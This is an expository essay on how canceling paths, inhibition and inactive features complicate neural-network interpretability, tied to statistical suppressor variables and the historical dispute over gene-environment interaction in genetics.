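| Path | Contribution | Effect of removing only this path | Effect of keeping only this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → c → d | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 0 | −4 | 4 |

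Only the contributions add up to the correct output, 0. Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, because either removal eliminates it, while keeping one path at a time misses the product, which needs both inputs. In this example, the contribution is the average of the two patching effects and equals the Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a path's effect over all combinations of the other paths being present or absent. The contribution and the Shapley value don't always agree in more complicated networks.

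The contributions of a's two paths cancel, so a method that scores whole units would report that a contributes nothing. Yet switching a off would raise the output from 0 to 2. Completeness guarantees that the contributions add up, but not that a unit's contribution predicts the effect of removing the unit.

#### A silent neuron

Liu and colleagues then trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 neurons to recognise handwritten digits. It classifies more than 95% of test images correctly. They looked for a first-layer neuron that was often active and usually important, but whose contribution did not closely follow its activation. The one they chose is active on images of the digit 3 but contributes almost nothing to the logit for "3".

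Such a neuron has 128 × 128 = 16,384 paths through the next two layers. It could be silent because these paths are all weak, or because they are strong and cancel, and we can't tell which from its net contribution.

The paths canceled. Their positive and negative totals were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect, such as its positive effect on the logit for "9" and its negative effect on the logit for "8". Much of the cancellation was not visible in the second layer, where some neurons seemed to transmit almost nothing from the silent neuron even though the paths through them were strong and had opposite signs. The paths through other second-layer neurons were in fact weak.

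One neuron selected for being silent is weak evidence about the rest of the network, so the researchers also examined all 128 first-layer neurons for every combination of digit and logit. The cancellation ratio was typically about three times as large when they split a neuron's contribution among full paths as when they split it among its connections to the next layer. Networks trained from three different random starting points gave nearly the same distribution of ratios.

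Part of this increase follows from arithmetic. Splitting a contribution of +1 into +3 and −2 raises the absolute sum from 1 to 5, and no split can lower it, so a finer division never shows less cancellation. The size of the increase is informative, but a ratio for paths in one network isn't directly comparable to a ratio for neurons in another.

The researchers also checked the positive and negative totals by patching all the silent neuron's positive paths at once, then all its negative paths, then all of them together. The changes in output closely matched the totals the method had assigned, across all combinations of digit and logit. This is good evidence that the opposing contributions are real and not just a product of how the method divides up the output. The positive and negative totals also barely changed when the researchers replaced the black baseline with a grey, white or average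 image.

#### Finding the strongest paths

Calculating every path's contribution is feasible for one neuron in a small network, but not in a deep network. With a single blend, the strongest path would be easy to find, because taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and fast methods exist for finding the longest route through a graph without loops. This shortcut fails with many blends, because a path may be strong at one and weak, or of opposite sign, at another.

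Liu and colleagues therefore build paths one unit at a time from the input. For each partial path, they calculate an upper limit on the strength of any complete path that begins that way, using the largest possible product of the remaining slopes at each blend. The search always extends the partial path with the highest limit. Once a complete path is at least as strong as the highest remaining limit, no undiscovered path can be stronger. Continuing the search gives the second-strongest path, the third, and so on. This avoids the problem with IPE's search, which can discard a strong path because its last part looks weak.

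The search found the 100,000 strongest of about 10<sup>28</sup> paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. Within the range tested, its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of paths requested, but nothing guarantees this for other networks. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because storing the slopes between a pair of layers in GPT-2 small would take 2.5 terabytes. The method therefore can't yet trace paths between individual neurons in even a language model that small.

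Half of the digit classifier's output comes from a small fraction of its paths, but that fraction is still far too many paths to read. Fewer than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with around 1% of the connections in a layer and nearly 10% of the neurons. The network has about 1.6 billion paths, though, so 0.1% of them is 1.6 million, whereas 10% of the neurons in a layer is about 13.

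#### A vision transformer and a model of the retina

The method can also use larger units. Liu and colleagues applied it to ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies photographs, and grouped the paths by how they pass through two chosen layers. At each layer, a path goes either through one of 12 attention heads or around them along the residual stream.

For photographs of pill bottles, paths through a head in both layer 3 and layer 9 contributed little compared with paths through a head in only one of those layers. The two-head paths included both positive and negative contributions, whose patterns varied across the 50 photographs and sometimes reversed sign. The researchers found the same difference between one-head and two-head paths in layers 1 and 5 for all four kinds of object they compared. The two-head paths had a small net contribution because positive and negative contributions of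 similar size canceled. The researchers do not claim to know what these combinations of heads mean. Ranking such paths by their average over many images can be misleading because their contributions can reverse sign from one image to another.

In the last case, Liu and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from a mouse's retina as it responded to natural films. The network has two hidden layers with 16 channels each, which represent types of cell, so there are 256 paths to each output cell. In the cell they describe in detail, the strongest inhibitory paths led through the same second-layer channels as the strongest excitatory ones, and became active when excitation peaked. They suggest that this inhibition sharpens the cell's burst of firing rather than acting as a constant brake.

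The strongest paths do better here than in the digit classifier. At one moment in the film, three of the 256 paths produced a pattern of sensitivity to light that correlated at 0.95 with the full model's. These paths show what the cell was responding to, but explaining the timing also requires the inhibitory paths. The model only approximates the retina. Across 36 cells, the median correlation between its predictions and the recorded activity was 0.42, or 0.60 after correcting for noise in the recordings.

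### Cancellation in faster methods

Language model researchers usually rely on quicker estimates, and cancellation can distort these even when the researchers only want a component's total effect. Attribution patching, for example, multiplies the change in a component's activity by the slope of the output with respect to that activity. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the slope overstates the indirect effect by just 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, which makes the component look 25 times less important than it is.

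Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed an early fix, GradDrop, in *AtP*. It repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time ignoring the paths through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. If the indirect effect in the example passes through one layer of a 12-layer model, ignoring that layer gives an estimate of 5. Averaging this with the other estimates and applying the method's correction for the component's own layer gives about 0.46. This is more than twice the true effect, but overestimating a component does less harm than missing one, because researchers can check the highest-scoring components by actually patching them.

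In a test on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, using a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the ranking of three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had badly underrated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect if indirect paths had canceled most of it. The third had no direct effect to cancel, but its indirect paths may have canceled one another.

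GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to occur only on particular prompts. It also has a narrower purpose than Complete Path Contribution. It is meant to recover a total effect that the estimate missed, so a component whose actual total effect is close to zero would ideally still get a low score.

#### Adding scores across a sentence

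Adding or averaging scores can itself cause cancellation, because a connection between two components operates at every token in a prompt and may help at one token and hurt at another. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured this effect in GPT-2 small using the sentences about Mary and John. They ranked the connections twice, once by adding up the absolute scores at all positions and once by adding the signed scores within each sentence before taking absolute values. Of the top 1% of connections in one ranking, 17.1% were missing from the top 1% of the other. Rankings made by the same method from different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9%.

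Absolute values prevent cancellation, but they can rank a connection with small effects at many positions above one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay and colleagues therefore score each position separately and let the circuit include a connection at some positions and not others. They tested this on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to choose a later year. The resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as ordinary ones, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

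Separate scores are harder to combine when sentences have different lengths, so the researchers divide each sentence into spans with similar roles. For example, "war" in one sentence corresponds to "Black Plague" in another. They then add up the signed scores within each span and average the totals over the sentences. Scores can therefore still cancel within a span or between sentences.

#### Choosing edges by sign

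Even with accurate scores, researchers must decide which edges to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that selecting edges by absolute score alone often produces circuits that misrepresent the model. Such a circuit may contain too many edges that lower the correct answer's score. They proposed filling a fixed share of the circuit with the highest positive scores and choosing the rest by absolute score.

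This change improved results in three of six combinations of model and task and worsened them in the other three. For GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John, it nearly halved a measure of the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, from 0.0411 to 0.0221. The best share of positive edges also varied, so the researchers had to tune it for each combination.

The sign of an edge isn't always stable either. When Nikankin and colleagues recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the data, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others. Filtering out these edges helped find circuits that perform well on the task, but it often made circuits worse at matching the full model, perhaps because some of the unstable edges are still part of how the model works.

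The example with S and T shows why attention to signs may not be enough. The full output is 1.2, and suppose we can keep at most two of the three paths. Choosing by absolute strength keeps both paths from S and gives 0.2. Choosing the two positive paths gives 6, which is much worse. Keeping only T, the weakest path, gives 1.0, the closest of the three. The two paths from S nearly cancel, so a small circuit is more accurate if it includes both or neither. A method that scores each path separately cannot detect this, even if it gets every sign right.

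## Suppressors and silent components

A variable can improve a prediction even if it is uncorrelated with the outcome. Paul Horst observed this in 1941, according to Tzelgov and Henik's review, *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991). Horst called such variables suppressors because they remove irrelevant variation from another predictor.

In his best-known example, which Kim (2019) revisits in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, a measure of technical ability predicted how well pilots navigated. Verbal ability had almost no correlation with navigation, yet adding it to the equation substantially improved the prediction. A plausible reason is that people who read well score higher on a written technical test, whatever their technical skill.

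Suppose the technical test has a correlation of 0.5 with navigation, the verbal test has a correlation of 0, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. If r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the predictors' correlations with the outcome, and r<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between them, the regression coefficients in standard deviations are

b<sub>1</sub> = (r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>12</sub>r<sub>2</sub>) ÷ (1 − r<sub>12</sub>²)

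b<sub>2</sub> = (r<sub>2</sub> − r<sub>12</sub>r<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (1 − r<sub>12</sub>²)

This gives 0.5 ÷ 0.64 = 0.78 for the technical test and −0.3 ÷ 0.64 = −0.47 for the verbal test. Together, the tests explain b<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>r<sub>2</sub> = 39% of the variance, compared with 25% for the technical test alone.

To see where the extra 14 points come from, suppose that a technical score is 0.8 × skill + 0.6 × verbal ability, and that skill and verbal ability are independent. Only skill helps with navigation, and its correlation with navigation is 0.625. The technical score's correlation is lower, at 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, because part of the score reflects verbal ability. Subtracting that part leaves skill, which explains 0.625², or 39%, of the variance in navigation, up from 0.5², or 25%, for the technical score. The coefficient of −0.47 on verbal ability does this subtraction,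 and it doesn't mean that verbal ability makes anyone a worse navigator.

### Three kinds of suppression

In 1974 Conger broadened the term to cover any variable whose inclusion increases another predictor's coefficient. Researchers now usually distinguish three kinds.

| Kind | Correlations with outcome | Correlation between predictors | Coefficients | Explained variance: better predictor alone, then both |
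|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0.5 and 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 and −0.47 | 25%, 39% |
| Negative (or net) | 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.44 and −0.06 | 16%, 16.25% |
| Reciprocal (or cooperative) | 0.4 and 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 16%, 40% |

The correlations in the second row come from Statistical Horizons' *When do suppressor effects occur*. All three are positive, but the second predictor has a negative coefficient. Wright's tracing rules help explain why. If the second predictor were related to the outcome only through the first, its correlation with the outcome would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The actual correlation is 0.20, and a small negative coefficient makes up the difference. Because 0.20 is below 0.24, the first predictor's coefficient must also exceed its correlation with the outcome, 0.4. Adding the second predictor hardly changes the explained variance, so a surprising sign can have little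 practical importance.

Typing could produce reciprocal suppression. Fast typists may tend to be less accurate, even though speed and accuracy both raise the number of correct words per minute. Each predictor then masks part of the other's contribution. Together they explain 40% of the variance, more than the 32% we get by adding what each explains alone.

The effect can also appear in real data. In *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling*, Shahar, Soffer-Dudek and colleagues (2021) studied 303 students' tendencies towards dissociation, which includes feeling detached from oneself, and flow, the enjoyable state of being absorbed in an activity. The two correlated at only 0.10. But students with better focus reported less dissociation (−0.41) and more flow (0.64), which lowered the correlation by 0.41 × 0.64 = 0.26. Holding focus fixed raised the correlation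 to 0.52. The researchers looked for a similar pattern in two other data sets and found it partly in one and not in the other.

Suppressors also occur in path models, as Maassen and Bakker show in *Suppressor Variables in Path Models*. They are relatively likely when the model corrects a predictor for measurement error, probably because the correction increases r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>12</sub> but doesn't change r<sub>2</sub>, which makes r<sub>1</sub>r<sub>12</sub> more likely to exceed r<sub>2</sub>. Correcting one predictor can therefore change the sign of another predictor's coefficient.

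### The shared algebra of mediation, confounding and suppression

The pilots' correlations fit several causal diagrams equally well. Call the technical test X, the verbal test Z and navigation Y. Adding Z to the equation changes X's coefficient from 0.50 to 0.78, and the gap equals the product of two other coefficients:

0.50 − 0.78 = 0.6 × (−0.47) = −0.28

MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood pointed out in 2000 that this calculation is the same for mediation, confounding and suppression. Only the causal interpretation differs, and it has to come from outside the data.

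| Diagram | Effect of X on Y | Meaning of the −0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation: X raises Z, which lowers Y | 0.50 | The indirect effect of X through Z |
| Confounding: Z raises X and lowers Y | 0.78 | An association that Z creates between X and Y |
| Horst's suppressor: Z raises X, and a hidden cause raises both X and Y | 0 | A change in the best weight for predicting Y |

In the third diagram, coaching a pilot to a higher test score would not improve navigation, because the score only reflects skill, so neither 0.50 nor 0.78 is an effect.

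Kim used the logic of causal discovery to conclude that classical suppression arises from the third diagram or a close variant. In the first two diagrams, the correlation between Z and Y can be zero only if two routes cancel exactly, which the no-cancellation assumption rules out.

Kim also noticed that a classical suppressor has the same place in the diagram as an instrumental variable, which economists use to estimate effects despite a hidden common cause. An instrumental variable is connected to the outcome only through the supposed cause. Here, dividing the suppressor's correlation with the outcome by its correlation with the technical test gives 0 ÷ 0.6 = 0, the true effect of the technical test.

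Simply adding the verbal test to the regression raises the coefficient from 0.50 to 0.78, when even 0.50 is too high as an estimate of an effect. Education researchers have long recommended including suppressors, while specialists in causal inference recommend leaving instruments out. Kim argues that both are right, because the first group wants better predictions and the second wants to know what causes what.

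### From suppressors to inhibition

The disagreement has a counterpart in explainable AI, where researchers give each input to a model an importance score. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) proves that several popular methods give suppressors nonzero scores. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) explains that in a linear model some of these scores are the model's weights, so verbal ability would score −0.47. Looking only at the inputs with the largest absolute scores doesn't solve the problem, because a real cause of good navigation with a weight of 0.3 would rank below verbal ability.

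Both papers treat this as a flaw because readers tend to assume that an important input is related to the outcome. That criticism is fair if the reader wants to learn about pilots, but a reader who wants to know how the model works should be told about the −0.47, because the model uses verbal ability and predicts less well without it.

Inhibition in a neural network differs from statistical suppression. A suppressor is defined by correlations in a data set, and it may stop being one when the analyst removes another predictor. An inhibitory component lowers another component's activity or an output's score, which researchers can confirm by changing the component and observing the effect. The typing example involves suppression, but a network that computed the same prediction would need no inhibition, since both weights are positive. A network that predicts used-car prices might have a negative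 weight on mileage, but mileage is not a suppressor if it also has a strong negative correlation with price.

The two do have a practical problem in common. In both cases, examining one component at a time can make something important look useless.

### Wheels in the wrong place

The car detector in InceptionV1, which responds to windows above wheels, is a simple example of inhibition. Liu and colleagues emphasise that it becomes selective by subtracting one pathway from another, and that excitation alone would not make it selective.

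Suppose, to simplify, that the detector adds 1 for each wheel in the lower half of an image and subtracts 1 for each wheel in the upper half. A photograph of a car with two visible wheels, both in the lower half, scores 2, and a picture with two wheels in each half scores 0. In the photograph, nothing activates the inhibitory connections, so a list of the strongest contributions would include only the excitatory ones. Someone who relied on that list would expect the second picture to score 2 as well.

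The wheel feature excites the detector from one position and inhibits it from another, so it would also be wrong to label the feature itself as excitatory or inhibitory. Liu and colleagues conclude that excitation and inhibition belong to paths rather than units.

### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the correct name in the sentences about Mary and John. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) looked at what it does in ordinary web text. In *Copy Suppression*, they describe a process with three steps:

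1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love".

A head that lowers the logit of "love" makes the correct word, "war", more likely without raising its logit. If "love" has a logit of 4 and "war" has a logit of 3, and we ignore all other words, the probability of "war" is 27%. Lowering the logit of "love" by 2 increases it to 73%. A method that measures only the effect on the correct word's logit, as IPE does, would give the head a score of zero.

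Much of the evidence comes directly from the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that the head lowers most. In a similar test of attention, when a token was predicted, the head attended most strongly to that same token 95.7% of the time. Because these tests use simplified inputs, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge, they also ran the model on web text after deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. Copy suppression alone reproduced 76.9% of the head's direct effect on the model's predictions.

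The head looked harmful in the earlier work because copying "Mary" is correct in those sentences. In ordinary text, copying is often a mistake, and the head improves the model's predictions overall. Like a suppressor's coefficient, the head's usefulness depends on what the other components contribute, and it has little to correct if none of them predicts a repeated word.

### Why a model doesn't say "I don't know"

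Unlike head 10.7, some components affect an answer by being inactive. For example, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar, and the model apologised instead of guessing. The apology came from a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks something. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan, features for known answers and known people inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

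An attribution graph for "Basketball" normally omits the suppression of the "can't answer" feature. Suppose the default features add 3 to this feature's input and the known-answer features subtract 5. The total is −2, which is below the threshold of 0, so the feature's activation is 0 and every edge from it has a weight of 0. Ablating the feature changes nothing, and neither does reducing the inhibition slightly, from 5 to 4.9. The feature becomes active only once the inhibition falls below 3.

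To test their explanation, the researchers activated the known-answer features, and the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin. Inhibiting those features in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model produce words that suggested uncertainty. But the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and the successful interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

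Suppression of refusal may also help explain some false answers. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-answer and known-person features were weakly active, and when the researchers strongly inhibited them, the model declined to answer. Recognising the name appears to have partly switched off the refusal, even though the model lacked the correct answer.

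*Do I Know This Entity?*, by Ferrando and colleagues, had found similar features using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into features much as transcoders do. Changing these features could make a model refuse to answer questions about people it knew, or invent facts about people it didn't. The paper also found that the features disrupt later attention heads that normally carry facts about a person to the end of the prompt. A second reason an attribution graph would miss this effect is that it keeps the attention patterns fixed.

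### Finding inactive features

The Anthropic team found the "can't answer" features by comparing the two questions and examining features active in at least one of them. The feature in the example above would have an activation of 3 for Batkin and 0 for Jordan, so it would stand out. Ameisen and colleagues expect such comparisons to be important in future work, but they also point out that choosing a pair of prompts gives up some of an attribution graph's ability to reveal mechanisms nobody had thought of. A researcher has to suspect that familiarity matters before thinking of Batkin as a comparison.

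Comparing prompts also suggests that the word "not" works only partly by suppressing the answer it rules out. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compares how far each component pushes the output towards the negated answer in runs with and without a negation. When the prompt ruled out Europe, attention in the middle layers weakly suppressed words such as "European", but it also promoted a representation of the negated idea. The method had trouble tracing the effect to individual features, because some were not interpretable and the whole effect was sometimes attributed to reconstruction error.

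Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features one at a time to see which inactive features switch on, which requires no second prompt. This would work in the example, because removing the −5 raises the input to 3, but it would fail if two features each contributed −5, since removing either would leave the input at −2.

Inhibitory connections are also easy to miss when we look at weights across all prompts. Many of these weights are interference, and a natural way to remove the interference is to keep only connections between features that are often active together. But if one feature reliably silences another, the two are seldom active together, so the filter would discard the connection between them.

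*DifFRACT* (2026), a method for tracing circuits in image generators, makes it easier to explain an inactive feature. It breaks down the feature's input before the threshold is applied, so the graph would show the +3 and the −5 even though the activation is 0. Negative edges show which features inhibit the feature. Each graph covers one feature at one position and one generation step, so researchers still need a way to choose which of the many inactive features to examine.

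Complete Path Contribution could in principle also measure the inhibitory path, but only with a suitable baseline, such as the Batkin prompt. As that prompt gradually changed to the Jordan prompt, the inhibition would grow from 0 to 5 and the feature's activation would fall from 3 to 0. The method would assign the path a contribution of −3, which is the whole change in activation.

A more radical solution is to design a model whose inhibition is easy to see. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) studies models that represent each word by several vectors, called senses, and add these using positive or negative weights. Negative weights made up 45% of the total absolute weight, and the trained model could not function without them. Every sense had a positive weight in some contexts and a negative one in others, much as a wheel can excite or inhibit the car detector.

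In the versions without an MLP, a sense's calculated contribution matched the effect of removing it almost perfectly. Adding an MLP made the typical estimate wrong by 43–48%, although the ranking remained fairly accurate (rank correlation 0.77 to 0.82).

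## Nonadditive effects: the dispute in genetics

The MLP made the estimates in the backpack models less accurate because it is nonlinear, so what one sense adds to the output depends on the others. Statisticians call this interaction, or nonadditivity. It is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Geneticists have argued about it since the 1930s. They wanted to know how much of a trait comes from heredity and how much from the environment, which has a clear answer only if the two effects add.

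### Two kinds of interaction

Suppose that A and B are fertilisers, and that a field yields the following amounts of wheat, in tonnes.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 3 |
| With A | 2 | 6 |

Fertiliser A adds 1 tonne on its own and 3 tonnes if the field already has fertiliser B, so the interaction is 2 tonnes. Together the fertilisers add 5 tonnes, but it is unclear how much of this to credit to A. If the farmer applies A first, A adds 1 tonne and B adds 4. If the farmer applies B first, B adds 2 and A adds 3. A's share is therefore 20% or 60%, although the field ends up the same. The Shapley value averages over the two orders and gives A 40%. That might be a fair way to split a bill between two suppliers, but it is a convention, and no measurement of the field could show that it is correct.

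Taking logarithms removes the interaction. A doubles the yield and B triples it, whether or not the other is present, so their effects add on a log scale (log 6 = log 2 + log 3). A now accounts for log 2 ÷ log 6, or 39%, of the change in log yield. But a farmer who sells wheat by the tonne still gets 2 tonnes more than if the separate gains simply added. Wang, Elston and Zhu (2010) discuss this dependence on the measurement scale in *The Meaning of Interaction*, and they think many geneticists without statistical training still misunderstand it.

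Suppose instead that each fertiliser helps on its own, but that the two together burn the crop.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 1 | 3 |
| With A | 3 | 1 |

A now adds 2 tonnes without B and takes away 2 tonnes with B. No rescaling that keeps the yields in the same order can remove this interaction. On any such scale 3 tonnes is still more than 1, so A still raises the yield in one column and lowers it in the other. The exclusive-or network in the section on cancellation has the same pattern. Rescaling also fails if A has an effect only when B is present, because two equal yields stay equal on every scale.

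We can therefore choose a scale for the first table on which a single coefficient is right for the arrow from A to the yield. In the second table, the coefficient would have to be positive for some fields and negative for others.

### Where Wright put the interactions

Wright knew that his method assumed linear relations. Bondari (1990), in *Path Analysis in Agricultural Research*, lists linearity and "complete additivity" among the method's basic assumptions. Bondari reports that Wright defended them in 1960 by arguing that an analyst can sometimes transform nonlinear relations into linear ones systematically throughout the diagram.

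This works for the first table but is harder in a longer diagram, because each variable needs a scale that suits both its causes and its effects. If two causes multiply to produce M, taking the logarithm of M makes their effects additive. But if M has a linear effect on Y, the relationship between log M and Y is curved.

Wright's diagrams also accounted for nonadditive effects. In his 1931 analysis of the IQs of Californian children, the first diagram treated heredity as everything that the home grade did not capture. The second went back a generation and defined the genotype more narrowly, as the sum of gene contributions that best approximates the child's ranking. The two definitions agree only if there is no dominance (interaction between the two copies of a gene) and no epistasis (interaction between different genes).

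Everything else went into the residual. Wright names three "very diverse elements" in it: dominance and epistasis, environmental factors that the home grade missed, and nonadditive joint effects of heredity and environment. He says the data could not separate them. The narrower definition therefore gave a minimum estimate for heredity, whereas the first diagram had given a maximum.

Heredity determined 81% of the variance in the first diagram, but *Missing compared to what?*, a review of research on heritability and culture, gives Wright's heritability estimate from these data as 0.50. Anyone who quotes only one of these figures takes a position on how to treat the interactions. Wright was open about this, but a residual can show only that something is missing from the additive account, not whether or how genes and homes interact.

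### Hogben against Fisher

The British embryologist and statistician Lancelot Hogben thought the interaction was the interesting part. In *Nature and Nurture* (1933), he discussed fruit flies with mutations that reduce the number of facets in the eye. The difference in facet number between two mutant stocks depended on the temperature at which the larvae developed. It therefore made no sense to ask how much of the difference was due to genes without specifying the temperature.

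R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, had invented the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a population among its sources, and he wanted to use it to measure the contributions of nature and nurture. He and Winifred Mackenzie had already looked for interactions in a 1923 study of potato varieties and manures, one of the first applications of the method. They found no significant differences in how the varieties responded to manure, and multiplying the effects of variety and manure fitted the yields better than adding them.

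When Hogben raised the problem with him in 1933, Fisher conceded in a letter that the analysis of variance accounted for only additive effects, but he doubted that a more complicated analysis would be much use in practice. He thought researchers could study unusual interactions individually, and that many of the others would become nearly additive if measured on a better scale.

Fisher's answer works well for fertilisers that multiply each other's effects, as those on his own potatoes seem to have done, but not for fertilisers that burn the crop when applied together. Hogben's objection also goes beyond the choice of scale. He wanted to know how a genotype and a temperature jointly produce an eye, and a term for the leftover variation in a population does not describe that process.

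James Tabery argues in his history, *Biometric and developmental Gene-environment interaction*, that Fisher and Hogben introduced two concepts under one name. Fisher's biometric concept is a departure from additivity in the variation of a population, while Hogben's developmental concept concerns how genes and environment work together as an organism grows. Tabery traces many later disputes, some acrimonious, to disagreement over which concept was appropriate. The answer also mattered for political reasons. Woodard (2025), in *The Statistical Cloud of Race*, connects Hogben's worry about misapplied statistics with his opposition to eugenics.

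### Lewontin on variance and causes

The dispute became fierce again after 1969, when the psychologist Arthur Jensen used a high heritability for IQ, about 80%, to argue that genetic differences lay behind the gap in average scores between black and white Americans. Richard Lewontin replied to this kind of reasoning in a short 1974 paper, *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. *Diversity and its causes* places the paper in his long campaign against biological determinism.

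Lewontin was responding to two articles by the geneticist Newton Morton and his colleagues. Morton had warned that a trait's heritability does not indicate how well an intervention would work. Lewontin agreed and gave the example of inborn errors of metabolism, which are genetic disorders, though doctors can treat some of them by changing the environment. But he thought it ironic that Morton still relied on the linear models that had caused the confusion, and he named path analysis as one of them.

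His argument starts with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one man only prepares mortar while his partner does all the laying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick would be a senseless way to decide who contributed more. In the same way, nobody can say how many inches of a person's height come from genes and how many from the environment.

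Scientists avoid this difficulty by analysing variation instead. They ask how much of a person's deviation from the average height goes with a deviation in genes or environment. Similarly, we cannot say how much of a rectangular field's area is due to its length, but we can divide up the variance in area across many fields. Suppose the fields have an average length of 10 and an average width of 5, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and that length and width are independent. Then length accounts for 25 units of the variance in area, width for 25, and their interaction for only 0.25. If the standard deviation of width doubles to 1, width accounts for 100 units, length for 25 and the interaction for 1. Width's share has risen from 50% to 79%, although area is still length times width.

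Lewontin calls this a local analysis because its result depends on the population. To describe the general relationship, he uses the norm of reaction, a table or graph of the trait that each genotype develops in each environment. In the invented example below, two genotypes are equally common and 80% of the population lives in mild conditions.

| | Cool (10%) | Mild (80%) | Hot (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
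| Genotype 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 14 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Average | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 |

The analysis of variance writes each individual's deviation from the overall average as

deviation = genotype effect + environment effect + interaction + everything else

An individual of genotype 2 in hot conditions has a trait of 6, 4 below the overall average of 10. The genotype effect is 0, since both genotypes average 10. The environment effect is −2, since the average in hot conditions is 8. That leaves −2 for the interaction. Over the whole population the variance is 1.6. The environment and the interaction each contribute 0.8, and genotype contributes nothing.

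The zero for genotype is a correct average, but genotype matters in both hot and cool conditions. If everyone lived in hot conditions, or everyone in cool conditions, all the variation would be genetic, with genotype 1 superior in the heat and genotype 2 superior in the cool.

Lewontin also uses norms of reaction to show that eliminating a source of variation need not reduce the total variance by that source's share, though people often suppose it must. In the example, moving everyone to hot conditions removes all environmental variation, but the variance rises from 1.6 to 4. Keeping the original conditions and breeding only genotype 2 removes all genetic variation, but the variance doubles to 3.2. This resembles the problem of removing one of several canceling paths, except that here the sizes of the effects depend on what else changes.

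Lewontin considers several reasons for assuming additivity anyway. One is that it is the simplest hypothesis. He dismisses this as prejudice, because some systems have large separate effects early on and mainly interactions as they approach equilibrium. Another is that an additive model is a first approximation, like the first terms of a Taylor series. He replies that such an approximation is useful near the point of expansion, so anyone who defends additivity this way concedes that the analysis is local. The same limit applies to Ameisen and colleagues' local replacement model.

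A test that finds little interaction would be a better reason to assume additivity, but a population may occupy only a small part of the norm of reaction. If everyone in the example lived in conditions between mild and hot, a test could find a consistent advantage for genotype 1 and miss the reversal in cool conditions. Lewontin adds that people can also assume additivity because it suits the conclusion they want. He accuses Jensen of drawing convenient norms of reaction for IQ without evidence.

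Lewontin admitted that evidence on real norms of reaction was scarce, and he thought it impossible to obtain for complex human traits because nobody can raise the same human genotype in many environments. For fruit flies, he had data from Dobzhansky and Spassky, who measured in 1944 how well larvae with different versions of one chromosome survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but most varied a great deal, and their curves crossed. Crossing curves are an interaction that no change of scale removes. The flies carried two identical copies of the chromosome, which is unusual in nature, so the data show that curves can cross but not how common this is in wild populations.

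Even a complete norm of reaction leaves out how the result comes about. Lewontin describes a causal path from metabolism of the amino acid tryptophan to skin colour, to discrimination in hiring, and then to a low income. In an analysis of variance, economic success would appear heritable, although employers could break the path by changing how they hire.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, accepts that heritability deserves criticism but objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect in a table and a measurable factor. Someone who knows that genotype 2 does badly in hot conditions still doesn't know which gene is involved, or whether the harm comes from the heat itself or the accompanying dry soil. Freese (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the social complexities of genetic causation*, found that several of Lewontin's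 correct observations were still underappreciated after 30 years.

### Path analysis on trial

Defenders of path analysis replied quickly. In *Path analysis of family resemblance in the presence of gene environment interaction* (1974), D. C. Rao and Newton Morton argued that an additive model is enough to reveal the main features of biological and cultural inheritance, even when genes and environment interact. They said the model exaggerates neither heritability nor the influence of a shared environment. They thus allowed that the additive assumption is false but maintained that the error does little harm.

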